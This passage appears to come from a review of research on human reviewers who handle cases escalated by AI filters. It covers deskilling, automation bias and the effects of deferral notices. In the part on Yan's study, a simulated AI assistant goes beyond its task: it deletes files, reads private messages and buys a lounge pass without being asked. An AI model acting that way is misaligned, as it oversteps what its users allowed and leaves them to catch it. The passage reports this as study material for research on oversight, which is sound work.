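The most obvious effect of removing routine cases is that reviewers get less practice. In the earlier example, the second stage of Anthropic's filter cut the queue from 867 cases to 57. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators who no longer do the routine work lose the skills they need when the automation fails, so they need more training than before. Reviewers of an escalation queue need those skills constantly, because they receive only cases the filter could not settle.

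A reviewer who no longer sees routine cases may also lose her sense of what is normal. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes this argument about bone marrow smears, in which pathologists count plasma cells to diagnose a blood cancer. These cells range gradually from normal to highly abnormal. If software handles the routine smears, the pathologist sees less of that range and may become worse at noticing when the software is wrong. The paper gives no measurements of this effect. It also recommends that models leave unusual cells to an expert, which would tend to fill the expert's day with unusual cells.

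Routine cases also let a reviewer check her own judgement, because most of them have a clear answer. An ambiguous case may never have one, so a reviewer who sees little else can work for years without learning whether she judges cases well. She also doesn't see the bad cases that the filter let through, which would show her where the filter tends to fail.

Easy cases might also give reviewers a rest. Three seconds on an obvious approval is a short break before the next hard decision, and without such breaks a reviewer may tire sooner. But if Dewis and colleagues are right about mind wandering, a long run of uneventful cases also harms attention, and some reviewers would do better without it.

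### Measured skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known measurement of skill loss after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Once introduced, the software was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date.

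The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the decline seems to have been in less dangerous growths.

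The software may not have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, during the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the increased workload could explain the decline. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not make clear whether later patients were assigned to unaided examinations purely at random. The study also does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

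With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than when they worked unaided before the software arrived. One explanation is that something else, such as workload or the mix of patients, lowered detection in all the later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that exposure weakened the doctors' own searching and the software only partly made up for it. They suggest the same effect may have led earlier randomised trials to overstate the benefit of such software, because the unaided doctors in those trials had also been using it. The Polish figures are compatible with either explanation.

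A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

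The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a decline might occur during use and fade afterwards. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software and may never have relied on it, though the confidence interval for their results still allows for a moderate loss. Training could matter too. In a very small study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that those who had learned with such software later performed better colonoscopies.

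Even if the Polish decline was real and the software caused it, "deskilling" may be the wrong name. A detection rate does not measure false alarms, so it cannot distinguish a loss of ability from a higher threshold or a shorter search. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and attend to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless only if doctors keep enough unaided skill for when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

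The comparison with an escalation queue is loose. The doctors still examined every patient, on many days without the software, whereas a filter removes whole cases, so reviewers could lose more practice than the doctors did. But reviewers must decide every case they still receive, while a doctor using the software can wait for a mark to appear on the screen.

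## How reviewers respond to being told a case was escalated

Most filter designers assume that people judge an escalated case as they would have without a filter. The learning-to-defer formula makes this assumption because it treats the person's answer to a case as the same whether or not the system defers. The usual way of evaluating a filter also makes it. Researchers collect answers to a whole set of cases from people working without a filter, then calculate how accurate the combined system would have been if those people had answered only the escalated cases.

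In practice, reviewers usually know that a filter has escalated the case to them. If a prompt tells a programmer that the filter could not decide whether to allow a command, she might take this as a warning and read the command twice, or she might conclude that the filter found nothing definitely wrong. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such a notice makes reviewers more or less cautious.

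### A notice that the model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, separated the effect of telling reviewers that a case was escalated from the effect of the case itself. They used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a conservation project that uses motion-triggered cameras. Wind and heat also trigger the cameras, so about seven in ten photographs contain no animal. A model classified each photograph as containing an animal or not, and deferred on about 1% of them. Its accuracy was 97.8% on the photographs it kept and would have been 57.7% on those it deferred.

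Bondi and colleagues chose 80 deferred photographs so that the model's predictions were right for about half of them. They asked 198 people whether each photograph contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. Before the test, participants learned what the model did and what deferral meant, and practised on ten examples. Nobody told them that the model had deferred on all 80 photographs.

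| Accuracy | No prediction shown | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The right-hand column is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report for each message.) Guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy averaged 60.4% with the notice and 57.4% without it. It averaged 57.8% with the prediction and 60.2% without it. Both differences were statistically significant. The prediction lowered accuracy overall because wrong predictions reduced people's accuracy more than right ones raised it.

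The notice raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when it appeared alone, even though it contained no information about whether a photograph had an animal in it. Bondi and colleagues believe that people inferred the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They recommend collecting data such as how long people take, which would test the idea.

Participants may instead have paid less attention than usual to photographs without a notice, which would produce the same numbers. They knew that the model deferred on some photographs, so they may have assumed that the unmarked ones were easy for the model. The experiment had no group working without any mention of a model, so the 58.4% is not a true baseline. If participants were only neglecting unmarked photographs, notices may not make reviewers more careful in an escalation queue, where every case arrives with one.

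Bondi and colleagues do not expect their result to hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. When two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, the notice helped both, but the messages' combined effect was somewhat different. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of research on people working with software agents, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. The choice of cases seems to have mattered more than the notice in that experiment.

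### Clinicians and withheld predictions

For each photograph, the model either answered a single question or did not answer. When a patient may have several conditions, a model can assess some and leave others to the doctor. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this with patients in acute respiratory failure, who may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, and a model scored the likelihood of each from 0 to 100.

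The 259 participating clinicians worked in hospitals across nine US states. Each read nine cases taken from real patients, with test results and a chest X-ray, and decided on diagnoses and treatments. They did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's scores, while 134 saw only some and read "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Before continuing, the second group had to select the correct meaning of this message, that the model's prediction for the condition could be positive or negative and that they should make their own assessment.

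Jabbour and colleagues picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions for withholding. The table compares decisions about those 28.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
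| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians both overtreat and undertreat. Withholding them removed the extra overtreatment but left the undertreatment unchanged. A simulation of this system based on the clinicians' unaided answers would have predicted that they would miss 31% of needed treatments, but they missed 42%.

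The increase from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, though the 95% confidence intervals are wide (22–42% and 31–53%). The shortfall in overall treatment accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not significant. The main outcome that Jabbour and colleagues had registered in advance was diagnostic accuracy, which recovered almost completely when the model withheld its wrong predictions. The evidence that withholding does harm therefore comes from treatment decisions, a secondary outcome, although it is the one closest to what happens to a patient.

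No working filter could have chosen those 28 predictions, because Jabbour and colleagues selected them using the right diagnoses, which they already knew from several physicians' review of each patient's record. About nine in ten of the selected predictions were wrong. A real filter can only estimate which predictions are wrong, so it would leave some wrong ones on display and withhold more of the right ones. Using known diagnoses let the experiment measure how clinicians respond to a notice without mixing in a filter's mistakes, but the 55% probably overstates how well withholding would work in practice.

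The other 107 predictions, which were right about 91% of the time, stayed visible to everyone in the AI stage. On those, clinicians made 76% of treatment decisions correctly without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% when the model withheld the rest. If all 135 predictions count equally, overall accuracy was about 73%, 75% and 77%. Clinicians with selective prediction did best overall but missed more treatments on the questions where the model withheld its prediction. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful missed treatments are compared with unnecessary ones, and Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

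The cases without AI always came first, which weakens the comparison with unaided work because the rise in missed treatments could be due to the order of the cases. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since the same clinicians did better than before on the visible predictions in the later cases.

### Silence read as "no problem"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. If so, the extra missed treatments were omission errors, even though the clinicians had read an instruction not to draw that conclusion.

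The missed treatments fit this well. When a patient had a condition and the model got it wrong, the visible score was on the "unlikely" side. Clinicians who saw these misleadingly low scores missed 41% of needed treatments, about the same as the 42% missed by those who saw the notice without a score.

But a clinician who reads the AI's silence as "no" should also give fewer unneeded treatments than she would without AI. The diagnoses fit that pattern, since clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer, which suggests a higher threshold for diagnosis. Unneeded treatments, however, stayed at about 40% while missed ones rose by 11 percentage points, which looks more like clinicians became worse at telling which patients needed treatment. The estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter, since the 21% rate of wrong diagnoses has a confidence interval from 10% to 39%.

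Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias as an explanation, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and think less about the pneumonia. This would help explain why the notice did no harm in the wildlife experiment, where a deferred photograph came with no other questions to distract reviewers. The two experiments also differ in participants, stakes and case difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

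Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld predictions (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). Bondi and colleagues thought that a sense of difficulty made people concentrate. If clinicians did concentrate more here, it was not enough to prevent the missed treatments.

Experience with similar tools may protect people. The share of needed treatments missed rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians and more men. Still, the difference raises doubts about the comprehension check, which everyone passed, because recognising the right definition on a screen is easier than applying it to a patient twenty minutes later.

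How people interpret an AI adviser's silence may also depend on the reason they are given for it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. They told one group that the adviser would give advice when it was likely to help, and it then answered "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. The other group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice. People who rated themselves as financially expert changed their answer to match it 53.3% of the time if the adviser had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had not. For everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%. The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between self-rated experts and everyone else, although the decline among non-experts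 was not significant on its own.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people interpret an adviser's silence through the explanation that comes with it. Their experiment does not test this, because everyone whose adviser was silent had read the same explanation. It also measured whether people accepted later advice, not how well they decided when the adviser was silent. On the two decisions where one group received no advice, the other group received a recommendation for an option no better than the best one they already had. These recommendations may have made the self-rated experts who received them less receptive to advice.

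If people make a judgement before learning whether an algorithm will offer advice, its silence cannot influence that judgement. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment in which Noti and Chen asked people to predict what defendants would do before trial. People gave their own estimate first, and an algorithm then showed its risk score only if it was likely to be more accurate than theirs. Their predictions were better than those of people who always saw the score. The experiment compared this approach with constant advice, so it does not show whether people did as well when the score was withheld as they would have with no algorithm at all.

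### Prompts that follow a filter or a user's own rule

Approving an agent's action differs from diagnosing a patient because the agent has already proposed an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport, but the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

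In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. In another, 44 people decided on only ten actions because a language model had already cleared eight of the required ones. Yan told this group that the assistant would handle actions it judged to fit the request and ask about those it was unsure of. The remaining 35 people first set rules for four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing for each whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. They then saw prompts only for actions under their "ask" rules.

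| | Every action shown | Routine actions pre-cleared | User's own "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that went beyond the task | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Approval of those prompts | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |

Pre-clearing made unrequested actions much more common among the prompts, and the share of them that people approved rose slightly, from 40.3% to 46.1%. This is weak evidence against the prediction that reviewers become stricter as prevalence rises. Yan reports no statistical test of the difference. Even if all 546 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +14 percentage points, and it should be wider because each person made seven of the decisions. The data are therefore compatible with a modest increase, no change or a slight decrease. Participants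 could also read what each action would do and compare it with the task, so the escalation itself gave them little new information.

The 66.8% is a conditional association. Everyone in the first two groups received a prompt for all seven unrequested actions, but in the third group each person's earlier choices determined which prompts she received. Ten of the 35 had ruled that the assistant should never read private information, so they received no prompts about it, although they were presumably the people most likely to refuse. In Yan's statistical model, the approval rate is 26.4 percentage points higher than among people who saw every action (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 38.1), but the model adjusts for which actions appeared and not for which people saw them.

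Selection of this kind probably does not explain the whole gap. The third group faced 245 unrequested actions. Its "ask" rules sent 199 of them to a prompt, its "never" rules blocked 31, and its "allow" rules let 15 run automatically. Even if people had refused all 46 actions they were not asked about, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54.3%, which is higher than in either of the other groups. Selection could explain nearly all of the gap for some actions, such as reading bank transactions. People approved 15 of the 23 prompts for this action, but those 15 are only 43% of all the times it came up in the third group, close to the 41% approval in the pre-cleared group.

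Recruitment adds another uncertainty. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers separately because fewer people had finished in that group. The main result holds in the original sample, where rule writers blocked 25.0 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who saw every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). But only 16 of the 94 people in that sample were rule writers, far fewer than an even split would normally produce. If some people gave up when they had to write rules, those who remained may have been more accommodating than the other groups.

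The study has a single author, and its participants spent about 11 minutes working through one scripted day, with none of their own money or data at risk. Yan preregistered the main comparisons but treats the analysis of approvals at the prompt as exploratory. An approval is also not always an error, because an action counted as overreach if the task had not called for it. For example, people approved the assistant's offer to phone the airport and confirm a flight in 98 of 109 prompts, and many of them probably thought the call was a good idea.

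### Belief that someone has already checked

A reviewer who knows that a filter has examined a command may assume that the filter has already blocked anything really dangerous. She would be partly right if the filter blocks the worst cases and escalates the doubtful ones. She would have been wrong in Yan's pre-cleared group, because the model could only allow or escalate actions, and it escalated all seven unrequested actions.

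If people believed someone else had already checked the actions, they should have approved a higher share after pre-clearing than when every action appeared. The share was higher but, given the rough interval, the difference may be due to chance. People with this belief should also decide quickly. Yan's participants spent an average of 7.9 seconds per prompt when they saw every action and 12 seconds when the model had pre-cleared the routine ones. The longer time does not suggest haste, but removing the easy actions would raise the average even if people spent as long as before on each of the others.

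The wildlife experiment does not support this explanation, since people became more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred. But deferral there meant that the model could not classify the photograph reliably, which gave people little reason to feel reassured. A reviewer told that a command "needs your approval" could much more easily assume that it has passed some earlier test.

People's beliefs about which cases a filter sends them can affect their judgement even without a notice on each case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies, all of which a filter had deferred on, as smooth or not smooth. Some people received equal numbers of each type, and others received 90% of one type, but nobody learned the proportions or received feedback. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of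 the images were smooth and 62% when 90% were. They also did worse on galaxies that were not smooth when those were more common.

Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix. After giving the same answer many times in a row, participants in the uneven groups were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer, as students do when a multiple-choice test seems to have too many Bs. This analysis was exploratory, and the result also fits the earlier finding that people without feedback widen a category when its members become rare. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that the filter has already dealt with the dangerous cases could make a similar mistake and approve too many of the cases it escalates.

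### Having asked to be asked

Yan's rule writers had requested the prompts they received. Someone who wrote a rule may see the prompt as a sign that her precaution is working, and feel that the action is safe because she was consulted. If so, writing the rule would make her more likely to approve.

Her choice of "ask" may also reveal an attitude she already had. She chose it over "never", which suggests she was willing to permit at least some actions of that type. In that case, the rule would identify people who already tend to approve, but it wouldn't change their decisions. This is the selection problem again, and Yan's study can only partly separate it from an effect of writing the rule.

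Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should perform similar actions automatically, ask first or never do them. When Yan added these answers to the model, the gap between the rule writers and the pre-cleared group barely changed, from 20.6 to 19.5 percentage points, so differences in stated preferences explain little of it. The rule writers also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for actions matching something they had earlier said an assistant should never do. People in the other groups may have changed their minds just as often, so this does not show that the rules caused it.

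After the task, participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between the rule writers and the others. These ratings do not suggest that writing rules made people feel especially secure, but a single question at the end of the session might easily miss a feeling that affected individual approvals.

"Ask" was also the most popular rule. The 35 participants chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 chose it for all four categories. Yan points out that "ask" postpones the decision, though it can look like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". Someone who picks it as a compromise has not thought much about what she would refuse, and may have no standard ready when the prompt arrives.

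### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An experiment can separate these explanations by giving randomly assigned reviewers the same cases and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to vary | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read silence as "no problem" | Whether the notice gives the actual share of withheld cases that were bad | When that share is high, reviewers miss fewer bad cases and reject more good ones |
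| Visible predictions draw attention away | Whether the model withholds one prediction or all of them | Reviewers miss fewer problems when it withholds all of them |
| Reviewers think someone has already checked | Whether reviewers learn that the filter blocks dangerous cases or only passes cases on | Those who think it blocks them approve more and examine less |
| Reviewers asked to be asked | Whether a prompt follows the reviewer's own rule or an identical rule set by someone else | Reviewers approve more under their own rule |

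The last comparison needs an extra step to deal with selection. Everyone would write rules, but for a random half of the participants the software would ignore them and show a prompt for every action. Approvals by people in that half who had chosen "never" would then show how much the missing prompts had distorted Yan's 66.8%. Only some of the prompts in that half could mention the participant's rule, to test whether the reminder affects the decision.

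Each experiment would also need a baseline group that works without a filter or any mention of one, since the wildlife study had none. The cases without AI should come at random points in the session, unlike in the clinicians' study. The set should contain enough good cases to measure false alarms.

Researchers could also ask reviewers what they think the system concluded about a case. A clinician who answers "probably no pneumonia" after reading that the model defers has misread the notice. If the clinician answers "no idea" and still withholds treatment, the mistake is a different one. Asking before the decision might make reviewers think harder than usual, so it would be better to ask afterwards, and only on a random sample of cases.

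## What a displayed machine recommendation does to the reviewer's judgement

Many escalated cases arrive with a risk score or a suggested decision. A programmer might see "probably safe" beside a deletion command, and a doctor might see a likely diagnosis. Such a label makes little difference when the evidence is clear, but it may determine the reviewer's decision when the case is ambiguous. The reviewer may or may not be right to rely on it in those cases.

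### How a score influences a judgement

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a risk score. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions their racial disparity widened.

A recommendation can change what a reviewer looks for. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. Reviewers may also search selectively. A programmer who has read "probably safe" might look for signs that the branches are old, find several, and stop before she reaches the branch a colleague updated yesterday.

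According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a machine's output the harder it is to check. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but so would good judgement, since a sensible person gives more weight to outside advice when her own evidence is weak.

When a case is ambiguous, it may be impossible to tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the machine was swayed by it or reached the same view independently. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that where people dispute the right outcome, as they do over fairness in hiring, it is hard to show that a machine had undue influence. Most experiments therefore use cases with an agreed answer. This lets researchers count errors, but they learn less about cases where competent reviewers would disagree.

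### When following the machine is correct

Suppose half of the deletion requests in a programmer's queue are bad, and a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection. She should reject any request with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being bad. One request lists old-looking branch names, which are four times as common in harmless requests as in bad ones. This lowers the chance that the request is bad from 50% to 20%, but that is still above 9%, so she should reject it.

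Now the filter displays "probably safe", a label that harmless requests also receive four times as often as bad ones. If the label comes from independent evidence, such as a server log that she has not seen, the odds that the request is bad fall again, to 1 to 16. That is a chance of about 6%, and she should approve the request. But if the filter read only the branch names, its label adds nothing to what she knows, so the chance is still 20% and she should reject the request. If she treats that label as independent evidence, she counts the names twice and approves.

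A reviewer with no useful evidence of her own does well to rely on the label if she knows how reliable it is on similar cases. Its overall accuracy can be a poor guide, because a filter escalates the cases that are hard for it to classify. For example, the wildlife model in Bondi and colleagues' experiment was far less accurate on the photographs it deferred than on those it kept. A reviewer who judged the model by the photographs it kept would trust its suggestions far too much on the ones it deferred.

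*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when to show a person a machine's prediction, given that she may double count the information they share. If the two have mostly separate information, she benefits from seeing the prediction even if she ignores the overlap. If the overlap is moderate, a weak machine's prediction makes her judgement worse and is better hidden. A sufficiently strong machine helps despite the double counting.

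Some evidence suggests that experts make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists working with AI predictions, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. These errors can partly cancel out, so a reviewer might give the machine's recommendation about the right weight on average, but too much when it reflects information she already has and too little when it adds something new.

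Recruiters seem to benefit when the machine gives them new information. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments in which recruiters saw reports of AI-conducted interviews. Candidates shortlisted using these reports passed a later human interview 17.5 and 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points. The reports improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information.

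### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that combines a language model with cited medical sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

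Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they had been wrong and CORA was right, and gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong. They therefore used some judgement about when to defer. They had also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, unlike reviewers who see the label and the case together.

CORA was also wrong more often in the cases that physicians had first answered incorrectly (about 20%) than in those they had answered correctly (9%), so its advice was less reliable where they most needed it. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from simply thinking again.

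Two pathology experiments report lower rates of harm, partly because they calculate the rates over all cases, including those where the machine was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Wrong advice changed a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while right advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so this happened in 10% of the cases where it could. The overall rate depends on how often the machine errs as well as on how people respond when it does.

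Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

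The group given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these averages cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did.

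The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. But in the respiratory-failure experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made fewer correct treatment decisions with wrong AI predictions than without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

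*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known earlier experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

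Dratsch and colleagues showed that experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, though the suggestions in their study did not come from a working system. Later experiments have used real model output, sometimes with errors added, and some have measured the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. The effects vary too much by task and scoring method to say whether clinicians have become less susceptible since 2023.

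Some of this influence may not show up in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial in which researchers could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the comparison did not look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong.

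### Professionals overseeing discriminatory recommendations

A recommendation can also be wrong in a way that is hard to see in any single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It asked each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between the two job or loan applicants in each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had performed well.

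One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, participants chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

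Yet the generic AI affected the outcome. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. A small influence in the same direction on every choice can change who is hired overall, even if most individual decisions look independent. An organisation that checked only how often its staff agreed with the machine would miss this effect.

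The experiment also shows that advice can be useful even when it is based on facts the reviewer already has. The AI used only characteristics that the professionals could see, but it had learned from 528 applicants how those characteristics related to performance. Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had always followed its advice, though following the generic AI would have meant discriminating.

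### People also ignore good advice

Physicians can also neglect good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

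Some of that gap may have arisen because the physicians asked the model less complete questions than the researchers did, rather than because they refused to believe it. Later trials found clearer benefits. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care in a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, and AI assistance improved diagnosis in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

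A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering more than 100 experiments, also found that combinations of people and AI did not, on average, beat whichever of the two was better alone. Infosys BPM's *a blueprint for designing a human-AI collaboration model* gives the example of detecting fraudulent reviews, where AI alone was 73% accurate and the combination 69%. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* explains that the results were better for creative work than for decisions.

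The meta-analysis is better evidence about showing a recommendation on every case than about escalation. Only three of its experiments divided a task between the person and the machine according to their strengths, as an escalation queue is meant to do, so it does not settle whether escalation works. It does give organisations a reason to test whether the recommendation adds anything to the reviewer's own judgement.

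### Less effort with a better machine

A reviewer may also put less work into a case because she expects the machine to be right. Suppose a weak machine is wrong in 15% of cases and the reviewer checks everything, catching 80% of its errors. Wrong decisions fall to 3%, ignoring good recommendations she rejects by mistake. A better machine is wrong in 5% of cases, but if she stops checking, 5% of decisions will be wrong. Stopping may be reasonable from her point of view, because the chance that a check will find an error has fallen from 12% to 4% and each check takes just as long.

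Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a formal model of this trade-off and tests it with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job with the help of an AI of randomly assigned quality. Their task was to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, according to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Recruiters with the lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) adds that experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI and did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better AI.

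In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect on accuracy was small. Participants in the online experiment judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers measured *V*(*x*), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly when the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true.

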